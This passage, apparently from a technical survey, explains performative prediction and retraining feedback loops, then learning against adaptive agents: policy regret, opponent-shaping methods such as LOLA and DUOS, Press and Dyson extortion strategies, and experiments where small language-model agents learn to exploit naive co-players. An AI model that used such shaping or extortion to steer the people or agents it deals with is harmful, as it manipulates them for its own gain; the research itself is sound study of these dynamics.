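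This answer has the opposite sign to the signal. If the service predicts that a good video will do one minute worse than average, it ranks the video low, and the watch time relative to average is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, as predicted. Videos with s = 1, 2 and 3 get predictions of −1, −2 and −3, so the best one comes last. Retraining would change nothing, and an accuracy audit would find nothing wrong. If the random variation in watch time does not depend on the model, this answer is also performatively optimal, because it leaves only that variation as error. Neither stability nor optimality therefore implies that the model ranks videos by quality.

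A stable model also does not necessarily return to the same place after a disturbance. Starting from −0.9 instead of −1, unregularised retraining gives −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 2.2. A service is unlikely to reach −1 by retraining, but it could jump there by using the formula without checking the sign of 1 − b.

The recovery fails in several situations:

- If the first two models are identical, the formula divides zero by zero. If they are nearly identical, random error in the data can swamp the steps. Later in the run above, the models move from 0.312 to 0.325 to 0.330, so an error of 0.005 in the last one would double the final step or wipe it out.
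- If s or b drifts between rounds, the formula attributes the drift to feedback. With δ = 0, suppose that s rises from 1 to 1.5 after the second model. The models run 0, 1, 3.5, and the estimate of b is 2.5 instead of 2. A holdout group on a frozen model can show whether this is happening.
- If b = 1, the service can recover it, but no stable model exists, because no prediction equals itself plus 1.
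- If b differs between videos, the service has to estimate it for each one separately, and can do so only where the predictions moved.

### How much old data to keep

A team also has to choose whether to retrain on the latest batch alone or include earlier data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that combining data from earlier deployments can reach a stable model faster, and for a broader class of problems. But Hardt finds a case in which old data slows learning a great deal. When a language model trains on a mixture of human text and text from the previous model, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the human text by the model-generated share of the mixture. With 10% fresh human text, 90% of the gap remains after each round, so seven rounds more than halve it. If the team keeps everything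 in a growing pool, and 10% of each addition is fresh human text, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t^0.1 after t rounds. Halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the team has already run. The calculation assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly, so it leaves out errors from finite samples.

Hardt's video example suggests how to reconcile these findings. If b is −0.9, as it might be when drivers crowd onto a road that an app predicts will be fast, each model overshoots the answer in the opposite direction from the one before. Training on only the latest batch multiplies the size of the error by 0.9 each round, while training on the average of the last two batches multiplies it by about 0.67 in the long run. If b is +0.9, the models approach the answer from one side, and the same averaging slows them down by raising the factor from 0.9 to about 0.93. A team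 should therefore keep more old data if its models alternate around the answer and less if they approach it from one side.

### Mixing models at random

In the school example, training on all past data stops the swings, because each new prediction is the average of the outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, and so on, approaching 1/2. Half of these models lead the school to help and half do not, so about half of the recorded outcomes are dropouts, and no single prediction fits them better than 1/2.

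Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for any no-regret algorithm. The team saves every model the algorithm produces and picks one at random for each new prediction. People respond to the model that was picked. On average over the resulting data, no single model would beat this mixture by more than the algorithm's regret per round. If its total regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 50, the possible improvement is at most 0.05. The guarantee holds without any limit on sensitivity, because a no-regret algorithm keeps its regret low even against an opponent who chooses each round's loss after seeing the model. People's responses, however abrupt, cannot make the problem harder than that opponent could.

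The models have to come from such an algorithm. Mixing the alternating 0s and 1s from the school's original method would give a loss of 1, while a fixed prediction of 1/2 would have given a loss of only 1/4 on the same data.

Finding one stable model can be far harder. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. This holds even with squared loss and a response that changes linearly with the model's settings. It also holds when ρ is only slightly above 1. For a stability error of 0.001, their proof covers problems with ρ of about 1.07. The result concerns the worst case among models with many settings, so it is consistent with easy cases like Hardt's single prediction.

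Stability for a mixture means that its regret is low, so it shares regret's weakness of judging each alternative on data that the alternative did not produce. Hardt's example shows how much this can cost. Take s = 1 and b = 2 again, and suppose that the service caps predictions at 10 minutes either side of average. Training on all past data gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, where it stays. People then watch 21 minutes above average, and 10 is the closest prediction allowed, so the mixture is stable in the long run. Its squared error is also far higher than that of the other models:

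| Model when s = 1 and b = 2 | Prediction | Average outcome | Squared error, apart from random variation | Order of the better-than-average videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised, δ = 4 | 1/3 | 1⅔ | 1.8 | Correct |
| No-regret mixture, capped at 10 | Nearly always 10 | 21 | 121 | Lost, if all reach the cap |
| Stable model from the formula | −1 | −1 | 0 | Reversed |

Farina and Perdomo acknowledge the problem and cite earlier examples in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss. A mixture can also give two identical loan applicants different predictions on the same day, which a bank may find hard to justify.

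The method can also fail when the loss is not convex, meaning roughly that it is not bowl-shaped. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) constructs a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls at least 1/4 short of stability. Training a neural network usually involves a non-convex loss, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to neural networks.

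That paper also addresses how many models must be deployed. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. With no-regret methods, the number of deployments grows with a power of 1/ε, where ε is the stability error the team will accept. Farina and Perdomo's new method needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of settings, so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number. The method deploys a model, uses the gradient on the resulting data to rule out part of the remaining range of settings, and repeats. At the end it calculates how often to use each deployed model.

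They prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. Large models would therefore need many deployments, since even a model with 20 settings needs on the order of a hundred to reach an error of 0.01. If ρ is at most 1, the team can replace the mixture from this method with a single model whose settings are the mixture's average, and so avoid treating people at random.

### When the world drifts as well

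In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine data that respond to the model with a share w of outside data, which the model does not affect but which may drift over time. The outside data make convergence easier, because each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − w) × ρ instead of ρ. With ρ = 1.5, retraining might never settle without outside data. If half the data come from outside, the factor is at most 0.75, so each round brings the model closer to the current stable model.

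However, the stable model now moves with the outside data, and feedback can magnify the movement. In Hardt's example with b = 1.5 and w = 0.5, if the outside average rises by 0.1 a month, the stable prediction rises by 0.2. A service that retrains monthly would close a quarter of the gap each time and eventually stay 0.8 behind. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the total extra loss from retraining grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

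A simulation tested the theory on a credit dataset of 30,000 people, with simulated applicants who adjusted their finances to raise their scores. A larger share of outside data reduced the extra loss when that data stayed fixed, but increased it when the data jumped at random every round. The applicants' responses came from a formula, so the simulation confirms the theory's logic but cannot show how large either effect would be at a real lender.

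### Aiming for the optimum

To reach a performatively optimal model, a team has to estimate how the data would change in response to the model. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 10m items a day at a profit of m dollars each. At m = 6, it sells 40 items and earns $240. If it treats sales as fixed, raising m by a dollar seems to add $40. But it would also lose 10 sales worth $6 each, so its profit changes at a rate of 40 − 60 = −$20 per dollar, and it should cut the price. The best margin is $5, which earns $250. A shop that retrained on each day's sales but ignored this response would keep raising its price as long as it was selling anything.

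Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, use this kind of pricing problem to compare methods:

- **Plug-in methods** fit a model of the response, such as the line 100 − 10m, and optimise against it. They need little experimentation afterwards, but they go wrong if the fitted model has the wrong form.
- **Derivative-free methods** treat the response as a black box. In Lee and Zrnic's version, the team splits the population at random, gives each half a slightly different model, and moves towards the one with the lower loss.
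- **Gradient-based methods** estimate the direct effect and the effect through the data separately, as in the calculation for the shop. An earlier method called PerfGD takes the second effect from past deployments. It needs less data, but it can fail when successive models barely differ, as the recovery of b does.

Hamaguchi and colleagues' method is gradient-based, but it measures the response again at each step by nudging every setting up and down. A model with 20 settings therefore needs 41 deployments for a single step. The data required for their guarantee grows with 1/ε⁵, where ε is the error, so halving the error can take 32 times as much data. The method is also guaranteed to reach only a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best overall.

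The choice of loss matters more when the learner models the response. For the shop, profit is the real goal, so a better method earns more. For the video service with b = 2, a perfect method that minimised prediction error would arrive at −1 and place its best videos where few viewers would see them. The service would have to optimise something closer to its real goal, such as viewers' satisfaction, measured independently of where the video appeared.

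### How speed decides who leads

D(θ) describes the data after people have finished responding to a model. If a service retrains every night and viewers take months to lose trust in it, last night's data reflect only the start of their response. An estimate of b from three nightly models would be too small. The team can keep one model in place until the signals stop changing, and estimate b from the data collected after that.

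Anagnostides and colleagues note that a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium and an optimal model to Stackelberg play with the learner leading. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that updates more slowly becomes the leader. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it, so its designers should anticipate how they will adapt. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers do best to anticipate how the filter will react. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then came back.

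The learner can do better by following. In one example, a learner predicts an outcome from a feature, and people can raise the feature by up to 2 units to get a higher prediction. Without gaming or noise, the right weight on the feature would be 1.

| | Amount of gaming | Learner's weight on the feature | Learner's loss | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
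| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the learner leads, people game the feature as much as they can whatever its weight, so the learner gives it little weight. Both sides do better when people lead, because they then game the feature less, knowing that more gaming would lower its weight. In the first section's game between a video service and a viewer, however, the service gained by committing first, so neither role is always better.

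The result depends on people acting as a group. One applicant among thousands barely affects the next model, so each would gain by gaming the full 2 units while the others held back, and the advantage would disappear. The result also depends on the learner being unable to add a constant to its predictions. If it could, it would subtract any shift shared by everyone, and the order of play would not affect its loss. The safer conclusion is that a team should compare how fast it retrains with how fast people respond before interpreting their data.

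### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | What the team gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments show a weak, gradual response, with ρ well below 1 | Retrain on fresh data | A stable model, usually close to the optimal one | Outside drift moves the target faster than retraining follows |
| The response is strong, and only the order of the items matters | Regularise, or rescale after each round | The right order, with unreliable levels | Items with stronger feedback rise above better ones |
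| People act on a cut-off, or successive models keep alternating | Mix models from a no-regret algorithm | Data on which no single model would do better | The loss may still be high, and similar people get different predictions |
| The team can run experiments and state its real goal as a loss | Model the response | A chance of reaching the optimum | A wrong model of the response, or a loss that rewards making people predictable |

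## Learning alongside agents that are also learning

The retraining methods above treat people's response as a fixed rule, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. If the other agents are also learning, their response depends on what they have learned so far, and the same action can earn different rewards at different times. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a change in one agent's strategy changes which strategy is best for the others. When they adapt, the first agent's best strategy changes again.

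Suppose an uploader can win extra views with misleading titles or misleading thumbnails, and the video service has time to check only one of them each day. The service could ignore the uploader's learning and choose what to check by averaging over the uploader's whole record. If the uploader used misleading titles for 60 days and then misleading thumbnails for 30, the service would keep checking titles for another month. The service could instead track the uploader by looking only at the past week. It would then notice the switch within days, but the uploader could switch back just as fast.

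A more sophisticated service could model the uploader's policy. If it finds that the uploader switches tricks after being caught three days in a row, it could check for the other trick on the fourth day. This works until the uploader notices. Finally, the service could model how the uploader learns from its checks. If it tosses a coin to decide which trick to check for, the uploader has no pattern to learn.

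This section starts with methods that simply track the other agent and ends with learners that try to influence what the other agent learns. Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

### Policy regret

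Suppose a learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the learner always defects, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, 104 in total. Its ordinary regret is zero, because always cooperating against the same record of one cooperation and 99 defections would have earned only 3.

But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated every time too, and the learner would have earned 300. Its policy regret is therefore 300 − 104 = 196. A learner that does always cooperate has zero policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 200, because ordinary regret is calculated as if defecting against the same 100 cooperations would have earned 500.

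Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined the measure. Let u_t be the reward in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done up to then, and let a_1, …, a_t be its actions:

- ordinary regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)
- policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t)

Ordinary regret is calculated by changing only the learner's current action, while policy regret is calculated by replacing its whole history of actions. The comparison here is only with constant actions, so it leaves out better plans, such as cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which would have earned 302.

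No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every possible opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent who never forgets the first move. For example, a viewer might cancel her subscription for good if the first recommendation is a comedy, and otherwise stay for good. A service that starts with comedy half the time will lose, on average, half of what it could have earned. No later recommendation changes what it earns, so learning can't help and its ordinary regret is zero. A service that always avoids comedy will fail with a viewer who cancels if the first recommendation is anything else.

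### Holding each action for a block of rounds

The learner can do better if the other side's memory is limited, so that its behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions. (For tit-for-tat, m = 1.) Arora, Dekel and Tewari handle this case by slowing down an ordinary no-regret algorithm. The learner plays each action the algorithm chooses for a block of τ rounds, then gives the algorithm the average reward for the block before it chooses again.

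Against tit-for-tat, this reverses which action looks better. The table shows the average reward per round:

| Length of block | Cooperate, after cooperating | Defect, after cooperating | Cooperate, after defecting | Defect, after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 rounds | 3 | 2.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 rounds | 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1 |

When a learner playing against tit-for-tat compares actions by their payoffs in single rounds, defecting looks better whatever the learner did before. When it repeats each action for a block of three or more rounds and compares the blocks' payoffs, cooperating looks better, because most of tit-for-tat's moves in each block are responses to the repeated action.

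If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the slower one has policy regret of at most:

τ R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

Suppose there are a million rounds, rewards lie between 0 and 1, m = 1, and the algorithm's regret over J choices is √J. With blocks of 100 rounds, the algorithm makes 10,000 choices, so its regret is √10,000 = 100 per round of a block, or 10,000 over all 100 rounds. In the first round of each block, the other side is still reacting to the previous block, which adds at most another 10,000. A possible unfinished block adds at most 100. The total is at most 20,100, or about 2% of the maximum reward. Ordinary regret would be only 1,000. In general, the method turns a bound of order T^(1/2) over T rounds into one of order T^(2/3).

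*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) cites a later proof that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate when the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The learner does not need to know m exactly, but its blocks must be longer than m.

### When both sides have low regret

A learner can't always keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues give an example in which repeating the same action earns 1/2 per round. Switching after two identical actions earns 1, but whenever the last two actions differ, the next round earns nothing. The best plan is never to switch, but ordinary regret then grows by 1/2 every round, because a one-off switch would have earned 1/2 more in that round. The learner can keep ordinary regret low only by earning almost nothing.

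They also show that this conflict disappears when both sides use no-regret algorithms that are stable, so that their choices barely change if a few recent rounds are altered. Each side then has low policy regret as well. Standard algorithms such as multiplicative weights are stable in this sense.

Two players can both have low policy regret and still earn far less than they would by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating against the same move, so a player whose regret is at most 50 over 1,000 rounds can have cooperated in at most 50 of them. Two such players will defect in almost every round and earn about 1 each per round instead of 3. Both have low policy regret, because always cooperating against such a player would have earned almost nothing. Low policy regret shows only that no constant action would have done much better. To reach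 mutual cooperation, the players need conditional strategies like tit-for-tat, and each needs to consider how the other will respond in later rounds.

Another difficulty is that the learner's choices can determine which other agents get to learn. In *Learning to Interact with Learning Agents*, Singla, Hassani and Krause (2018) consider a site that picks discount coupons from several marketplaces. Each marketplace learns from customers only when the site picks its coupon. If the best marketplace starts badly, the site picks it less often, which slows its improvement. They prove that no selection method can guarantee the site will do nearly as well as if it always used the best marketplace, even if every marketplace uses a good learning algorithm. The guarantee becomes possible if the site can withhold some of the feedback from the marketplace it picks.

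### Games in which the learner sees only part of the state

A service sees clicks but not whether a viewer is annoyed, so it has to learn about the situation and her reactions at the same time. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves that policy regret can still grow as slowly as √T in this setting, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on √T. T now counts episodes, each with several steps, and the benchmark is more demanding because it covers policies that react to what happens within an episode.

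The algorithm keeps every model of the game that fits the data so far, picks the most optimistic one, and plays the best policy for it. It keeps that policy for an epoch, and the maximum length of an epoch doubles each time. If the data contradict the optimistic model, the epoch ends early. Long epochs mean few policy changes, so the extra loss caused by the other side's memory grows only with log T.

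The faster rate depends on stronger assumptions. The other side must follow a fixed rule that depends on the learner's last m policies, or on older ones with rapidly fading weight. Many learning algorithms violate this assumption because they give equal weight to everything they have seen. The rule must also be smooth, so that a small change in policy causes only a small change in response. This excludes people who act on a cut-off, like the school in the earlier example. Finally, the learner must be able to infer enough about the hidden state from a few steps of observations.

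### Looking ahead through the other side's update

Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour to influence what another learner will learn. The "opponent" can be any other player, including one the learner wants to cooperate with. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) started this line of work with a method called LOLA.

LOLA is easiest to understand by comparison with a naive learner, which adjusts its policy in small steps towards higher reward while treating the other side's policy as fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two sides' settings and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA makes a different calculation:

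1. It assumes that the other side is about to take a naive step, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the other side's step size.
2. It aims to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that step. For small steps, this is roughly V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. It works out how this changes with θ₁, including the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂.

With one setting on each side and a step size of δ for the learner, the result is:

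Δθ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

The last factor measures how much a change in the learner's behaviour alters the direction in which the other agent learns. The factor before it measures how much the learner gains when the other agent changes.

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability y in every round. The learner cooperates with probability r if the other player has just cooperated, and never otherwise. With the payoffs above, their average rewards per round are:

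V₁ = 1 + 4y − ry − ry²

V₂ = 1 − y + 4ry − ry²

At r = y = 0.5, raising r directly lowers the learner's payoff by 0.75 per unit, because the learner gives up chances to exploit the other player. A naive learner therefore lowers r. But a higher r also makes cooperation more rewarding for the other player. The slope of V₂ in y rises by 3 for each unit of r, and the learner's payoff rises by 3 for each unit of y. If η = 0.1, this indirect effect adds 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9. The total is +0.15, so LOLA raises r and becomes more reciprocal. If η were below about 0.083, LOLA would lower r too, so the result depends on knowing how fast the other player learns.

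Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and averaged −1.06, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for pairs of naive learners. In matching pennies, which has the same structure as the uploader example, LOLA learners settled on tossing a fair coin in 98.8% of cases, and naive learners never did.

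LOLA's central assumption, that the other side takes a naive step, is false when both sides use LOLA. A second-order version assumes that the other side uses ordinary LOLA, which is also false when both sides use the second-order version. The error did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA learners scored −1.04 each and a second-order learner facing LOLA did slightly worse, at −1.17. These results don't show that the assumption is safe in other games.

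The LOLA update also depends on how the software represents a policy. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) started two neural networks with different weights but identical behaviour, and a single LOLA update made them behave very differently. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in permanent defection. Their version, POLA, limits how much each update can change behaviour instead of how much it can change the weights, and it reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably.

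### Shaping without a model of the other side's learning rule

LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs, learning rule and step size, and accounts for only the opponent's next update. Later methods treat the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) plays many episodes against a learner that updates after each one, and adjusts itself to maximise its reward over all of them. It can learn by trial and error that early generosity brings more reward later, without a formula for the opponent's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes a successor, SHAPER, that does the same with a single network whose memory carries over between episodes. In both methods, the shaper changes its own weights much more slowly than its opponent does, which puts it in the leading role described in the previous section.

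*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a computer search to find the learning rule itself. The rule, DUOS, uses only the learner's own payoffs and experience. It starts each contest with a random policy and updates it after every 20-round match. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both sides cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%.

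To check that DUOS was shaping its opponent, Lee and colleagues reran the contests with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation in the original contests therefore depended on how DUOS changed its behaviour over time. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both sides cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

They also ran a tournament with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. The table gives average rewards per round for five of the methods. LOLA and POLA had to estimate the opponent's policy from its actions, while M-FOS had access to it.

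| Method | Earned against a naive learner | What the naive learner earned | Average against all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.18 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.91 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.94 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.96 |

LOLA came close to equal cooperation with the naive learner, while the others exploited it heavily. DUOS had the highest average score even though six of its eight opponents outscored it head to head. Against LOLA, for example, it earned 2.58 to LOLA's 2.76, a higher score than an agent gets by winning a match in which both sides mostly defect.

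### Extortion

Shapers can exploit a learner because the learner responds to incentives. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies that make cooperation the other player's best option while keeping most of the gains. One of them cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the other player defected
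- 7/26 after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 0 after both defected

Against a player who always cooperates, this strategy ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3.73 per round and the other player averages 1.91. If the other player always defected instead, their average would fall to 1, so a learner that follows its own interest will learn to cooperate and accept the unequal split. The extorter's gain over mutual defection, 2.73, is three times the other player's gain of 0.91.

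Two extorters of this kind end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after a mutual defection, and each earns only 1. But each would earn more against the other by cooperating more, so if both are still learning, both have a reason to become more cooperative.

### Advantage alignment

Advantage Alignment is a cheaper method that leaves out LOLA's look-ahead. It assumes that the other side is Boltzmann-rational with some β, applied to each action's expected total reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, explain the resulting rule. The learner trains as usual, but replaces its own advantage A₁ with:

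A₁(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of its past A₁) × A₂(now)

A₂ is the other side's advantage from the learner's current action, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an action would leave the learner 1 worse off and the other side 3 better off, and βγ = 0.5. If the learner has recently done well, with a past sum of +2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = +2, and training makes the generous action more likely. If the past sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −4, and training makes the action less likely. The learner therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. Training requires knowing the other side's advantages, but using the finished policy does not.

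Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied the rule to a simulated economy with five companies, three investors and a century of climate risk. It produced more total wealth than standard reinforcement learning, with less spending on reducing emissions. However, individual and collective interests hardly conflicted in the original simulation, so the team had to make the climate 70 times as responsive to spending to create a dilemma.

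Outside support for the method is weak. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the original prisoner's dilemma result in any of six runs. The code for that experiment was not public, so they had to rebuild it, and an error in their version could have caused the failure. Juan Duque and Aaron Courville worked on the original paper and on both of the later ones described here, so the successes in those later papers are not independent confirmation.

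### Tests on language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of opponent shaping between language-model agents. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D". Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. One player, the naive one, received the previous round's moves and updated its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, also received a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only at the end of the trial.

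After training, each pair played 100 games. The averages per round, over five runs for each shaping experiment, were:

| Game | Two naive players | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Two naive players ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper always got its opponent to hunt the stag. Giving one naive player extra information did not reproduce the shaping results, so the slower training matters too.

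In the other two games, the naive players ended up worse off than if they had picked a safe strategy and stopped learning. Always defecting would have earned them at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and tossing a coin would have averaged 0 in matching pennies. Press and Dyson's extorter, by contrast, leaves its victim better off than mutual defection would. The experiment is strong evidence that one small model can exploit another that learns naively, but it does not show how a larger model, or one with more memory of the game, would do.

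Piche and colleagues studied what happens when language models train against each other. They used a prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, a game of dividing items, and a game in which players exchange messages before dividing coins. Ordinary reinforcement learning led several open models to play greedily in all three, even though earlier training had made them cooperative. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, which cooperated too readily. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and punished greed. A naive learner trained against a fixed copy of one of these models failed to exploit it and became more cooperative.

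### Cooperation through adaptation within a game

Shaping methods usually assign one side to learn fast and the other to learn slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent can do both. The agents were small neural networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. As the history grows, such a network can change its behaviour without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The weights change only between batches of games.

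Each game had 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator when only one side defected. Agents played half their games against another learning agent. In the other half, they faced a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had. Under these conditions, agents trained with either of two algorithms learned to cooperate with each other.

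Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving so that the frozen agent's adaptation led it to cooperate on unequal terms.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within a game, and the weight updates reinforced this from game to game until both cooperated.

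In the full experiment, these effects occur together. The random opponents force agents to keep adapting within each game, which leaves them open to extortion by other learning agents. Mutual extortion then turns into cooperation because each agent, like each of Press and Dyson's two extorters, would gain by cooperating more.

Two further experiments support this explanation. One removed the random opponents, so agents had no need to learn how to adapt. In the other, agents were told at the start who they were playing, so they had no need to work it out. Agents ended up defecting in both. The second experiment kept the same opponents as before, so a mixture of opponents is not enough to prevent defection if agents can tell them apart without observing their play.

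The third step was less reliable with one of the two algorithms, a standard method called A2C. Extorters trained with A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting. Lee and colleagues also failed to reproduce an experiment with mixed opponents from the 2025 paper that first proposed this route from extortion to cooperation, though they were again working from their own reconstruction.

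Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work for large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. But Piche and colleagues' models could also learn in context, and they still became greedy when trained against each other, so in-context learning alone is not enough to produce cooperation. This is consistent with the experiment without random opponents, but it doesn't show that adding such opponents would make language models cooperate.

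### From matrix games to larger settings

Most of these results come from matrix games, in which two players choose between two actions and a small table gives the payoffs. In these games, researchers can calculate exactly what each side could have earned. But the games leave out much of what makes shaping difficult, and results have often weakened when researchers added some of it back.

In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other player's policy from its moves. DUOS did not shape its opponents in this game, because its rule ended up almost identical to a standard learning algorithm. The method in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), which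 is designed to influence what other players believe, improved behaviour in simple games, but its results in games with hidden roles were sensitive to technical settings.

A shaper that has learned to exploit one kind of learner can do badly against another shaper, so changing the opponents can matter as much as changing the game. In Chicken, each player wants to drive straight while the other swerves, and both get nothing if they crash. M-FOS and SHAPER always drove straight because they had trained against naive learners, which give way. When paired with DUOS, which did not give way either, they mostly crashed.

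The small games show that an opponent can exploit a learner without ever seeing its weights or payoffs, so keeping a model's details secret is not a sufficient defence. They are much weaker evidence that learning agents will end up cooperating outside the laboratory, where there may be hundreds of agents with unclear payoffs and no fixed rounds.

The amount of practice is also unrealistic. Lee and colleagues trained one version of DUOS on 256,000 complete learning histories, each starting again from a random policy. Each viewer of a video service learns only once, so training a shaper this way would require simulated viewers who learn as real ones do. The experiments with games do not show how to build them.

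## Limiting what others can gain by steering the learner

The shapers in the previous section needed practice before they could exploit another learner, but a counterpart that already knows the learning rule can do so without any. It can calculate which action will make the learner behave more favorably to it later, and accept a small loss now to get that behavior.

### A buyer who refuses on purpose

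Suppose a seller offers an identical item every round, such as an advertising slot. It asks 0.7 and drops the price to 0.3 for good after one refusal. The buyer values each item at 0.8. Over ten rounds, the buyer can accept every offer or refuse once:

| Buyer | Purchases | Total paid | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 at 0.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Refuses once | 9 at 0.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The refusal costs the buyer 0.1 now and saves 0.4 in every later round. If play never ends and the buyer has a discount factor of γ, honesty is worth 0.1/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing therefore earns the buyer more whenever γ exceeds 0.2, meaning the buyer values the next round more than a fifth as much as this one.

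The seller could not detect a problem from its own records. Against a buyer who refuses any price above 0.3, a price of 0.7 would have earned nothing, so the seller's ordinary regret is close to zero. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that a better no-regret algorithm makes things worse because it reaches the low price sooner. Policy regret does not help either, because a buyer who decides in advance never to pay more than 0.3 is not reacting to the seller.

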